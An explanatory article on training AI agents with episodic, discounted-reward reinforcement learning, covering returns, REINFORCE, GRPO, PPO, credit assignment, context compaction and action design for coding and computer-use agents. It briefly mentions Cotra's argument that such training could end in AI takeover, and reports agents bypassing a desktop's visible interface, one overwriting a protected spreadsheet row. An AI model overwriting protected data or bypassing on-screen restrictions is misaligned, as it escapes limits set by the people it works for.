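# Episodic reinforcement learning with discounted reward as a way to train capable AI agents

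## The training setup and its terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. The agent observes its situation, acts, sees the result and sometimes receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions that led to high reward more likely. In episodic reinforcement learning, the agent learns from separate runs, called episodes, and the environment resets after each one. Discounting means that a reward counts for less the later in the episode it arrives. Programs that play video games have long learned this way, and developers now use similar methods to turn language models into agents that write software, search the web and operate computers.

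### Cotra's description

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, imagined a company, "Magma", using this method to train a single neural network, "Alex", as a very capable general agent. Alex is trained to do everything a scientist or engineer could do remotely from a desk, including writing code, running design software, looking things up, sending messages and training other models. It receives an image of a computer screen and produces a keystroke or a mouse movement. Cotra chose the screen and keyboard for concreteness, and expected a real system to use input and output formats better suited to a machine.

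Reinforcement learning comes late in Alex's training. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in large collections of text, video and other data. It then learns to imitate the action a person would take after a given sequence of observations, using data such as screen recordings and keystroke logs from Magma's staff. At that point Alex does roughly the sorts of things people do on a computer, whereas an untrained network would produce random keystrokes.

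Alex then works through a long series of episodes. Each episode is a sequence of timesteps, whose number can vary like the number of moves in a chess game. A timestep consists of an observation, an action, a new observation and sometimes a reward. The action can be a "no-op", which just lets time pass. The reward can come from a human judgement, a game engine or another model's output. Training pushes Alex to maximise the discounted sum of future rewards up to the end of the current episode. Cotra calls this sum "reward" for short, but its usual name is the return, which distinguishes it from the reward at a single timestep.

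Alex trains on a wide range of tasks. It might solve mathematics puzzles for a reward that rises with speed and accuracy, play games for their score, or write software that people and automatic checks grade for speed, bugs and style. Cotra called the strategy "human feedback on diverse tasks" because she expected human judgement to be essential, although evaluators could defer to an automatic score where a good one existed.

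She meant the setup as a concrete example of the most straightforward route to "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to cause explosive progress in science and technology. It combined existing techniques, changing only the scale of the model and the difficulty and variety of the tasks. She argued that such training would probably end in an AI takeover unless developers took specific countermeasures. Her central forecast had more specialised models than this scenario and a less clear line between training and deployment.

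### States, observations and policies

The standard mathematical model of this setup is the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A chess state meets this condition if it includes the arrangement of the pieces and a few facts about castling and repeated positions, because the earlier moves then have no further effect on what can happen next.

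An agent at a computer seldom sees the whole state, so the partially observable version of the model adds a set of observations and a rule for the probability of each observation in each state. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) defines these terms for an agent that repairs software. The state is the whole software environment, including the file system, source code and running processes. The observation is only what the last command printed. A bug in a file the agent has not opened is already part of the state, but the agent still has to find it.

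Since the latest observation may leave out something the agent saw ten steps earlier, the agent acts on its history, the full record of observations and actions so far:

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ to each action $a$ after history $h$, where θ stands for the neural network's weights, the numbers that training changes. In a language-model agent, the model is the policy. An action is then a string of tokens, or word fragments, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The basic learning rule needs these probabilities, and training software can read them directly from the model.

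Earlier reinforcement learning on language models needed little of this formalism. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes training on human preferences as a "degenerate" decision process with a horizon of one. The model saw a prompt, wrote a response and received a score, and then the episode ended. Nothing was hidden from the model, and there was no later situation for its response to change. Hidden states, histories and returns start to matter once the model takes many actions in an environment that responds to them.

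### Returns and values

Number the actions in an episode from 1 to $T$, and write $r_k$ for the reward that follows action $k$. The return from timestep $t$ is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k.$$

In the return from the start of the episode, the reward that follows the nth action is multiplied by $\gamma^{n-1}$, so the first reward counts in full. With γ = 1 the return is the plain sum of the rewards, and with γ = 0 it is only the immediate reward. An equivalent form, $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$ with $G_{T+1} = 0$, lets a program compute every return in one pass backwards from the end.

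The sum stops at $T$, so it excludes rewards in the next episode, however large they are and even if something in the current episode helped cause them. This is what Cotra's phrase "up to the end of the current episode" means. Discounting, by contrast, gradually shrinks the weight of more distant rewards, but never to zero if γ is above zero.

A return describes one episode that actually took place. The value function describes what to expect:

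$$V^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid h_t = h\,],$$

the average return from history $h$ onwards if the agent keeps following policy π. For a task with a single reward of 1 for success and γ = 1, the value is simply the probability of success. Suppose an agent that has found the right file goes on to finish the job four times in ten. The value at that point is 0.4. If one particular next action would raise the chance to 0.6, that action has an advantage of 0.2, the amount by which it beats the policy's average. Values belong to a policy as much as to a situation, and the same half-repaired program has a higher value under a more skilful one.

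### A coding agent with 20 turns

For example, a coding agent might have to make a failing test pass within 20 turns. A turn is a timestep in which a language-model agent writes one whole response or tool call and receives the result. The agent can run commands, open and edit files, and submit its work. Submission ends the episode, and the training software runs the test and gives a reward of 1 if it passes or 0 if it fails. Every earlier reward is 0, and if the agent has not submitted by the end of turn 20, the episode ends with no reward.

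This is a simplified version of the tasks that Golubev and colleagues used. Each of their tasks included a problem report from the code-hosting site GitHub, a failing test suite and an isolated copy of the software. The 0-or-1 reward is common in such work. In *SWE-Master* (2026), for example, the basic reward for a repair is 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

One successful episode might run as follows. The software is an online shop that ignores customers' coupons. The last column gives the return from each turn onwards, using an illustrative discount factor of 0.95.

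| Turn | Observation | Action | Reward | Return, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A report that the shop ignores coupons, and the name of the failing test | Run the test | 0 | 0.77 |
| 2 | An error message: the test expects a total of 90 and gets 100 | Open the file that computes discounts | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3 | The discount code, which turns out to be correct | Open the shopping-cart file | 0 | 0.86 |
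| 4 | Cart code that works out the discount but returns the old total | Edit the line so that it returns the new total | 0 | 0.90 |
| 5 | A confirmation of the edit | Run the test | 0 | 0.95 |
| 6 | A message that the test passes | Submit | 1 | 1.00 |

The single reward follows the sixth action, so its weight at the start is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 0.77. With γ = 1, every entry in the last column would be 1. The agent earned nothing for running the test on turn 5, although the test passed, because only a submission is scored. An agent that repaired the code and then kept checking it until turn 20 without submitting would end with a return of zero.

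Turn 2 was unnecessary because the discount file contained no error. An agent that went straight to the shopping cart would have finished in five turns, with a starting return of 0.81. Turn 2 still has a return of 0.81 in the actual episode, because an action's return includes all the discounted reward that follows it, whether or not the action contributed. For the same reason, a sensible action can have a low return. If the agent had made a faulty edit on turn 4 and submitted without checking, its decision to begin by running the test would have had a return of zero.

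### The basic learning rule

The simplest way to learn from such returns is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Williams published in 1992. The current policy runs a batch of episodes, choosing its actions at random according to its own probabilities. The training software computes the return after each action. It then changes the weights so that each action the agent took becomes more likely, in the situation where the agent took it, by an amount that grows with the return. The new policy runs new episodes, and the cycle repeats. In symbols, with $N$ episodes in the batch and a small step size α:

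$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_n} G_t^{(n)} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_t^{(n)}\big).$$

$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make the chosen action more probable, and the return sets how far to move. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for training language-model agents, starts from this rule and treats each whole response as one action.

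The rule follows from maximising the expected return at the start of an episode, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[G_1]$. The gradient of $J$ with respect to the weights θ equals the expected product of the return and the gradient of the whole episode's log-probability. That log-probability is a sum of terms for the agent's choices and the environment's responses. Only the agent's terms contain θ, so the environment's terms drop out of the gradient. The algorithm can therefore improve a coding agent by using the file system and running the test, without a model of how either works. An action cannot affect earlier rewards, so each action needs only the return from its own timestep onwards.

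(A strict derivation leaves an extra factor of $\gamma^{t-1}$ on each term, so that late actions in an episode would count for less in the update. The objective that Liu and colleagues write down omits the factor, as is common. With γ = 1 the two versions agree.)

One episode changes the policy only slightly. Suppose that on turn 1 the policy is equally likely to run the test or to start editing at once, and that one weight controls the log-odds between the two. In the successful episode above, the agent ran the test and the return was 0.77. With a step size of 0.1, the log-odds rise by 0.1 × 0.77 × 0.5, or about 0.039, and the probability of running the test first goes from 50% to about 51%. The same update also reinforces a mistake by making the detour on turn 2 more likely. The method relies on averages over many episodes, in which running the test first should precede success more often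 than editing blindly does and so become more likely overall.

Plain REINFORCE is noisy, and when rewards are 0 or 1, a failed episode doesn't change the policy because its return is zero. The usual remedy is to subtract from the return a baseline that doesn't depend on which action the agent chose. This reduces the variance of the update without changing its average direction. Zhang and colleagues name the value function as the common choice of baseline. If the policy succeeds four times in ten and γ = 1, a success then has a weight of +0.6 and a failure −0.4, so the agent learns from both.

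Estimating the value function usually takes a second network, which adds computation and can be inaccurate. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a descendant of REINFORCE that many language-model developers use, instead compares several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Golubev and colleagues, who used a variant of GRPO, started with ten attempts per task. If four of the ten succeed (reward 1) and six fail (reward 0), the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each success scores about +1.22 and each failure about −0.82. That score applies to every token the agent wrote in the attempt, including any detours. If all ten attempts succeed or all ten fail, every score is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

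### The setup in current use

Cotra's outline fits the published training of language-model agents in 2025 and 2026 fairly well, including the order of the stages. Golubev and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model already trained to follow instructions. It solved about 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and often failed because it formatted commands badly. The team ran the model ten times on each training task, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, and trained the model to imitate them. This raised its score to about 20%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. On two sets of newer problems kept out of training, the reinforcement learning stage raised the score from 22.5% to 35.0% and from 21.0% to 31.7%.

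These figures are good evidence that the method adds something beyond imitation, at least for software repair. They also show how much the method depends on its starting point, since an agent that never succeeds never receives a reward and the update has no signal to learn from. The imitation stage in Cotra's account serves the same purpose as the one Golubev and colleagues used, though hers uses recordings of people and theirs uses the model's own successes.

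The clearest departure is in the source of reward. Cotra expected human judgement to be central, but automatic tests supply nearly all the reward in these coding runs. *SETA* (2026), which trains agents to work at a command line, rewards the fraction of tests passed and adds a bonus of 0.2 for passing them all. *SWE-World* (2026) uses another language model to predict whether the tests would pass instead of running them during training, and this is one of the sources of reward Cotra listed. Human preferences are still used in language-model training more generally. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), lists reward models trained on people's comparisons among the main sources of reward, along with automatic checks and language models acting as judges.

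| | Cotra's description, 2022 | Language-model agents, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | A network that has learned to predict data and then to imitate people at a computer | A pre-trained language model, sometimes with a further round of imitation, as in Golubev and colleagues |
| Timestep | Observation, action, new observation and sometimes a reward; in the simplified picture, one keystroke | Often one turn: a whole response or tool call and its result |
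| Actions | Keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks, or a no-op | Text and tool calls, such as shell commands, file edits, searches and submission |
| Reward | Human judgements, game scores, automatic measures and outputs of other models | For coding agents, mostly test results at the end: 1 or 0, or a fraction of tests as in *SETA* |
| Discount factor | Below 1 by implication; no value given | Nearly always 1, according to Yang and colleagues |
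| End of episode | Depends on the task; length varies | Submission or a final answer, or a limit; in *SWE-World*, 150 turns, 108,000 tokens of context or 5,400 seconds |

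## Deciding what one timestep is and what the agent observes

Cotra's agent presses a key or moves a mouse at each timestep, while the coding agents described above usually write a whole response. A language model produces text one token at a time, so a designer can define a timestep in several ways. In their GEM paper, Liu and colleagues distinguish three options for what counts as an action: a single token, a whole response, or the entire interaction from first response to last. The choice determines where the designer can attach rewards, what the discount factor applies to, and how finely the learning algorithm can separate good decisions from bad ones, though the episode itself runs the same way.

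### Three definitions of an action

If each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the next state adds one token. Within a single response this transition is deterministic, as Yang and colleagues point out, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. Episodes run to thousands of timesteps. A reward could follow any token, but how much a single word fragment contributes is hard to judge, so developers who use this definition usually give a single outcome reward and set γ to 1. One suitable algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value function so that each token can have its own advantage.

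If each response is an action, an episode has as many timesteps as turns. A reward can follow any turn, and γ acts once per turn. A question answered in one response is then the one-step problem described earlier, which *SeeUPO* (2026) calls a "contextual bandit". GRPO suits this case because sampling several answers to the same question is easy. With many turns, comparing alternatives at every turn requires running several continuations from each one, a kind of branching that REINFORCE and PPO don't need. A full tree with ten alternatives at each of six turns has a million branches. Branching only from the turns of one recorded episode would need 60 extra runs, but the training software would have to restore the environment exactly as it was at each turn. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for deciding which actions deserve credit, reports that even an ordinary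 reset of such an environment can take seconds to minutes.

The third definition treats all the agent's responses as one long action, with the tool results as text in between. The episode now has one timestep, and the return reduces to

$$G_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{1} \gamma^{k-1} r_k = r_1.$$

When the whole episode is a single action, there are no later rewards to discount, so every γ gives the same return as γ = 1. GRPO becomes applicable again, but the return no longer reflects how quickly the agent finished. A repair that takes 6 turns and one that takes 18 both have a return of 1. If each response were an action and γ were 0.95, their returns would be 0.77 and 0.42. Liu and colleagues object that this removes the incentive to solve problems quickly, and in a guessing game they got the optimal search strategy only with γ below 1. A designer can still add a speed bonus to the final reward, but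 it applies to the whole episode and can't be targeted at the turns that wasted time.

The coupon repair from the previous section had six turns. Suppose each response was 200 tokens long, counting the reasoning and the command.

| What counts as one action | Timesteps | Where a reward can go | Return at the start, γ = 0.95 | Algorithms that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 1,200 | After any token, but in practice after the last | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ | REINFORCE, or PPO with a value for each token |
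| One response | 6 | After any turn | 0.77 | REINFORCE, or PPO with a value for each turn |
| The whole interaction | 1 | Once, at the end | 1 | GRPO and similar comparisons between attempts |

A γ of 0.95 per turn gives the agent a mild preference for finishing sooner, but the same γ per token shrinks the reward to almost nothing. If a turn is about 200 tokens long, a per-token γ would have to be about 0.99974 to have the same effect as 0.95 per turn.

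With γ = 1 and a single reward at the end, all three definitions give the same REINFORCE update. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the final reward multiplies each of these no matter how the designer groups the tokens into actions. The definitions give different updates once the designer discounts, adds rewards during the episode, uses a critic, or (as PPO does) limits how much one update can change the probability of an action.

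### One score for every turn

For a group of $M$ attempts with total rewards $R_1, \dots, R_M$, GRPO's score for attempt $i$ is the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_M)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_M)},$$

which takes the place of the return $G_t$ in the REINFORCE update. Unlike $G_t$, $A_i$ has no index for the turn, so it multiplies every action in the attempt equally. Some versions, including the one that Zhang gives, leave out the division by the standard deviation. This changes how much weight one task has relative to another, but every turn within an attempt still gets the same score.

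A failed attempt at the coupon repair shows the consequence. On turn 3 the agent tries to fix the discount code, which had no error, and breaks it. It later finds and repairs the real fault in the shopping cart, but the submission fails because the discount code is still broken. The table gives illustrative chances of success before and after each turn, based on the earlier assumption that four of ten attempts at the task succeed.

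| Turn | Action | Chance of success, before and after | Change | GRPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the test | 0.40 → 0.45 | +0.05 | −0.82 |
| 2 | Open the discount file | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 3 | Change the correct discount code | 0.45 → 0.10 | −0.35 | −0.82 |
| 4 | Open the shopping-cart file | 0.10 → 0.12 | +0.02 | −0.82 |
| 5 | Repair the real fault | 0.12 → 0.15 | +0.03 | −0.82 |
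| 6 | Submit without running the test | 0.15 → 0 | −0.15 | −0.82 |

GRPO makes the correct repair on turn 5 less likely by the same score as the blunder on turn 3. The changes in the fourth column add up to −0.40, which is the final reward of 0 minus the initial chance of 0.40, and they put most of the blame on turns 3 and 6. PPO aims at something like this column. Its critic estimates the value $V$ before each action, and the basic ingredient of the advantage is

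$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t).$$

PPO then adds the later differences, discounted, to this one to get the advantage, $A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 and a perfect critic, the advantages equal the changes in the table. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, each advantage is the actual outcome minus the estimated value, which gives −0.45 for turn 3 and −0.12 for turn 5. Raising λ makes the advantages depend less on the critic and more on what happened in the episode.

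Like REINFORCE, GRPO can still learn which actions helped by averaging over many attempts, but it needs more attempts as episodes get longer. If only one turn affects the outcome, the other turns' contributions to the update average out to zero over many episodes, but they add noise to any one batch. If these contributions are uncorrelated, the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the number of turns while the signal stays the same size. An episode of 64 turns would then need about 64 times as many attempts as a single turn for an equally precise update. Zhang gives a similar figure, a signal-to-noise ratio about 100 times worse for 100 turns, but cautions that no multiplier based on length alone holds in general.

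Episodes of this length are now common. The coding agent in *SWE-agent* (2024), using GPT-4, averaged about 15 turns on the problems it solved. Most of the solved tasks in *SWE-Master* took between 20 and 60 turns. Zhang cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode, or roughly 2,000 tokens a turn. A hard competition math problem can take 30,000 tokens, but the model writes them in a single response, with no tool results in between. In the 64-turn setup with one final reward, GRPO would apply one number to everything the agent wrote, so a wrong tool call on turn 3 of a failed episode would get the same penalty as dozens of sensible actions after it.

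### How the algorithms compare

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO, PPO, plain REINFORCE and their own REINFORCE variant in eight environments, using small Qwen3 models. Their PPO estimated a value for each turn. Their variant, return batch normalisation, takes the return after every turn in a batch, subtracts the batch average and divides by the standard deviation. GRPO did reasonably well in the three single-turn reasoning tasks but fell behind in two multi-turn games, Sudoku and guessing a number, where the agent received rewards along the way. PPO had the best return in the harder Sudoku environment but did poorly in Minesweeper, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training an accurate critic. Plain REINFORCE was a strong baseline in most environments, though not in Sudoku. The normalised variant matched or beat PPO and GRPO in all eight environments.

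The result supports the argument about credit mainly for tasks with rewards along the way. Liu and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.9 in the games, which their GRPO could not apply because it works with undiscounted totals. In a coding task with one final reward and γ = 1, the return is the same after every turn, so return batch normalisation, like GRPO, would give every turn in an episode the same score. It would differ from GRPO only in comparing attempts across the whole batch instead of within one task. Of the four methods, only PPO would still distinguish between turns.

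Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, tested sparser rewards in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. GRPO training often collapsed abruptly in both, especially with models that wrote long chains of reasoning, and PPO was more stable. They also argue that a token-level critic suits multi-turn tasks badly. Within a response, each new state adds one token that the model chose, but between responses it adds a block of text from the environment. A critic trained on both kinds of step tends towards an average and estimates each less accurately. Their version therefore estimates one value per turn, after the model has read the latest result, and applies one advantage to the whole response. This takes no more computation than the token-level version.

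These experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters on shopping tasks and puzzles. Golubev and colleagues nearly doubled the score of a 72-billion-parameter software-repair agent with a variant of GRPO, so training can overcome the handicap of a uniform score with enough attempts and a good starting model. PPO also has a practical advantage. GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group before it can compute any scores, and one attempt may take 15 turns while another takes 200. The policy may be updated during the wait, in which case the finished attempts come from an outdated version. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a method for training coding agents on very long tasks, uses PPO with one attempt per task partly for this reason. For long episodes with a single final reward, a critic seems worth using if the developer can train an accurate one, but no comparison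 at the scale of current frontier models settles the question.

### Histories and tool results

After defining a timestep, the designer still has to decide what the agent observes at each one. GEM lets the designer show the agent only the latest output from the environment, all outputs so far, all outputs and actions, or a summary. This choice can determine whether the agent is able to solve the task. In GEM's guessing game, the hidden number lies between 1 and 50. Suppose the agent guesses 25 and learns that the number is lower, then guesses 12 and learns that it is higher. With the full history, the agent can narrow the number to the 12 candidates from 13 to 24. With only the latest reply, it knows just that the number is above 12, which leaves 38 candidates. Training can't make up for the missing upper bound, because binary search requires both bounds.

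Most systems for tool-using agents keep the full history as one continuous text. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result, and the model goes on writing from there. The result is part of the context for every later token, but the agent did not choose it, so the training software masks it out of the loss, the quantity that the update reduces. If $x_j$ is the $j$th token of this text, the loss for one attempt is

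$$-A_i \sum_j m_j \log \pi_\theta(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}),$$

where the mask $m_j$ is 1 for tokens that the agent wrote and 0 for everything else. In the coupon repair, the error message "expected 90, got 100" influences the probability of opening the discount file, and training adjusts how the model responds to it. Without the mask, a successful episode would also train the model to write the error message itself. Masking matches the derivation of REINFORCE, in which the environment's terms drop out.

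Liu and colleagues note that keeping everything in one text is simple but rigid. The observation has to be the complete history, so the designer cannot remove old reasoning or replace early turns with a summary. GEM instead records each turn separately as an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. The designer can then build each observation in any form, and the algorithm still has the observation the agent acted on.

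### When the history no longer fits

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The 131,000-token episodes in Zhang's example would not fit in the windows of 64,000 and 80,000 tokens that Li, Hou and colleagues used in training. When the window is full, the designer can stop the episode, drop the oldest turns or have the agent write a summary. Dropping old turns is the simplest way to continue, but it may remove the task description or the one error message that explained the fault. Summarising, or "compaction", keeps only what the agent includes in the summary.

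In *CompactionRL*, compaction begins when fewer than 10,240 tokens of the context window remain. The software prompts the model to summarise the goal, the actions so far, the important observations, any unresolved errors and plausible next steps. The agent then continues with its general instructions, the summary and, normally, the last two turns word for word. It can do this up to three times, so a whole episode can use up to four times the original window.

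The agent can act only on what the summary preserves. If the coupon agent's summary omits that the discount file was correct, the agent may reopen the file or, worse, change it. Li, Hou and colleagues measured how much the summary matters by using GLM-4.7-Flash for all the coding and changing only the model that wrote the summaries. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified was 49.0% with the worst summariser, 50.5% when GLM-4.7-Flash wrote its own summaries and 55.5% with the best summariser. The evaluations used 200 sampled tasks, so the largest gap is 13 tasks, which suggests that the choice of summariser matters. The three-task difference between the two lower scores could easily be chance.

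Because summaries affect success, the team also trained the model to write them. Each summary is treated as an action, and its reward is the final result of the task. With this training, GLM-4.7-Flash solved 56.0% of the SWE-bench Verified sample, 5.5 percentage points more than the same model with compaction but without the training. A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, reached 66.4%, a gain of 6.6 points. Both gains include the general benefit of reinforcement learning, so they do not show how much better summaries contributed. The developers of GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model, used the method in its training.

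Compaction makes credit assignment harder, since one omission from a summary can cause a failure dozens of turns later. It also splits an episode into segments that the software trains on separately. If the software places the final reward at the end of every segment, a summary written 40,000 tokens before the episode ends appears to come just before the result. *CompactionRL* corrects for this by multiplying the advantages in a segment by $(\gamma\lambda)^N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens the agent wrote in later segments. The team used γ = 1, so only λ reduces the advantages.

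Li, Hou and colleagues decided against a separate reward for summary quality because a hand-designed measure may not capture which details the agent will need. *RECAP* (2026) does reward summary quality, giving more credit to summaries that change the agent's behaviour least from what it would be with the original context. This provides a more direct signal than waiting for the final result, and it doesn't require a person to list the important details. But it treats the agent's behaviour with the full history as the standard, even though a good summary might improve on that behaviour by removing distractions.

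*FoldAct* (2025) identifies a further difficulty. Observations ordinarily come from the environment, but an agent that summarises its history writes part of what it will later observe. Every update that changes how it summarises therefore changes its later observations, and the agent has to adapt to this shift as it learns. One response is to make summaries smaller and more regular. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent open a separate branch for a subtask and reduce it to a short summary once the subtask is complete. On research and software tasks, this agent matched or outperformed agents that kept the whole history, with an active context one-tenth the size.

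### Different situations that look the same

Suppose the coding agent's instructions omit its 20-turn limit, or a summary has dropped the count of turns used. The agent has just edited the code and thinks the edit has a 50% chance of being right. It can submit at once, or run the test and correct any error first. Testing first raises the chance of success to 90% if several turns remain. If only one turn remains, testing uses it up and the episode ends without a submission.

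| | Several turns remain | One turn remains |
|---|---|---|
| Submit now | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Check first | 0.9 | 0 |

The right choice depends on the turns remaining, but the agent's history looks the same in both cases, so its policy must assign the same probability $p$ to checking in both. If several turns remain in a fraction $q$ of such cases, the average success rate is

$$q\,[0.9p + 0.5(1-p)] + (1-q)\,[0.5(1-p)] = 0.5 + p\,(0.9q - 0.5).$$

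An agent that can't see the turns remaining does best by always checking if $q$ is above 5/9 and never checking if it is below. With $q$ = 0.8, always checking succeeds 72% of the time. An agent that can see the turns remaining checks only when it has time, and succeeds 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the time. More training can't close this 10-percentage-point gap, because the first agent can't tell whether it has time to check.

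The missing count also causes errors in a critic that receives the same history. For the agent that always checks, the critic's best estimate is 0.72 in both cases, although the true values are 0.9 and 0. Every failure on the last turn then gives a return 0.72 below the estimate, and the update makes checking less likely even where it was right.

Including "turn 19 of 20" in the observation fixes this problem, but the stated limit has to be correct. GEM's sample observations number the agent's past guesses and give a limit of 50 turns, yet in the example of an unsuccessful game the agent runs out after 10. An agent that relied on the stated limit would have no reason to finish within 10 turns.

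Much of what is hidden in a real task, such as the contents of unread files or the condition of a remote server, can't be put into a line of text. Zhang points out that a bad outcome may then result from a poor decision, a lack of information that no action could have supplied, or a sensible attempt to find out more. Opening the discount file on turn 2 was an attempt to find out more. Most current methods for assigning credit do not explicitly separate these three causes.

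When an agent trains on recordings of people who could see more than it can, the data may not show whether an action helped or harmed. Zhang constructs a case in which someone always picks one of two actions according to a hidden condition and always succeeds. The records never show either action under the other condition, so either action could be better on average. An agent that learns from its own episodes avoids this problem because its choices depend only on what it has observed, plus chance. Over many episodes, it tries each action under all the hidden conditions that fit the same history, so it can learn from the average results which one works better.

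## Choosing the actions, including doing nothing

After defining a timestep and deciding what the agent observes, the designer chooses the agent's set of actions. For an agent that uses a computer, the main options are keystrokes and mouse clicks, structured tool calls with named arguments, and free text such as shell commands or program code. The choice affects which tasks the agent can do and how many correct decisions in a row it must make to earn its first reward.

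### Keystrokes, tool calls and free text

Keystrokes and clicks are the most general set of actions, because they work in any program that a person can use, but they make episodes long. Replacing one line of code in the coupon repair might take 40 keystrokes and clicks. If the agent gets each one right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it gets all 40 right only 67% of the time. The right click is also hard to find by chance. *CUA-Master* (2026), a system for training computer-use agents, specifies mouse positions on a grid from 0 to 1,000 in each direction. A button 20 units square covers 0.04% of that grid, so an untrained agent clicking at random would almost never hit it.

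With a structured tool call, the agent could replace the line in one action by naming the file, the line number and the new text. The software can reject a malformed call, and the designer can leave out dangerous tools. But someone has to build the tools for each application, and the agent can do only what those tools allow.

Designers have less to build if the agent acts by writing free text, since a shell comes with the operating system and one command can rename a thousand files. But the agent has to learn which of the countless possible strings are useful. Yang and colleagues note that a language model normally chooses each token from its whole vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3, and then has to learn from the reward how to write valid commands. A designer can instead block any token that would break the required format, so that every command is well formed, though it may still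 not be sensible.

| Action set | Replacing one line of code | Easier to learn | Harder to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes and clicks | Dozens of actions | Using any program with a visible interface | Long jobs, precise positions, repetitive edits |
| Structured tool calls | One call | Valid actions and short routes to common goals | Anything outside the tools provided |
| Free text, such as shell commands | One command | Bulk edits, searches and checks, especially for a model that has read much code | When to use a command, and what else it will change |

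*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that use a mix of these options on 108 long tasks on a real desktop. The tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and involve office programs, design software and 31 simulated websites. The agent observes screenshots. In the main tests, Claude models acted through Anthropic's own computer-use tool, while the other models wrote short Python programs that moved the mouse and pressed keys. Some models could also send several actions at once. With this option, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in an average of 103 steps, compared with 18.5% in about 190 steps when it sent one action at a time. Sending actions in batches therefore cut the number of steps by almost half, while the difference in success was only about two tasks. The drawback is that the agent sees no new screenshot until the whole batch has run.

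Models given the same desktop also used it differently. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these and the visible interface. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 used the spreadsheet program and kept the row intact, but missed an approval elsewhere. Across the two models, agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. Editing files directly saves time, but the agent can also miss warnings and bypass restrictions that exist only on the screen.

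### Adding a shell helps only after training

A larger action set can make an agent worse at first. In *HybridCUA*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained the same 9-billion-parameter model with and without a shell and tested both versions on the original OSWorld, whose tasks are much shorter.

| Stage | Mouse and keyboard only | Mouse, keyboard and shell |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8% success, 31.6 steps | 18.4% success, 22.1 steps |
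| After imitation | 44.2% success, 26.3 steps | 46.0% success, 19.8 steps |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.4% success, 22.1 steps | 53.6% success, 14.0 steps |

Before training, adding the shell cut the success rate by more than half. Episodes became shorter because the agent failed sooner. *ToolCUA* (2026) describes a similar problem with application-specific tools, which untrained models either overuse or neglect. After reinforcement learning, the agent with a shell succeeded 3.2 percentage points more often than the agent without one and took 37% fewer steps. The reduction in steps is the more reliable result, since the difference in success rate could partly be chance. Some of the reduction came from the reward, which included a small bonus for using the shell on tasks where it helped and avoiding it elsewhere. Without that bonus, reinforcement learning shortened episodes by 18%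 instead of 29%.

The format in which the model writes its actions also affected performance. Chen and colleagues compared two formats using the same recorded episodes. One had separate tools for the mouse and the shell, and the other expressed every action, including mouse clicks, as a shell command. The agent could do the same things to the computer in either format, but after imitation it reached 46.0% with the single format and 38.8% with the separate tools. It may have been easier for the model to extend a format it had already learned from code than to learn when to switch between two.

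### The no-op and the wait action

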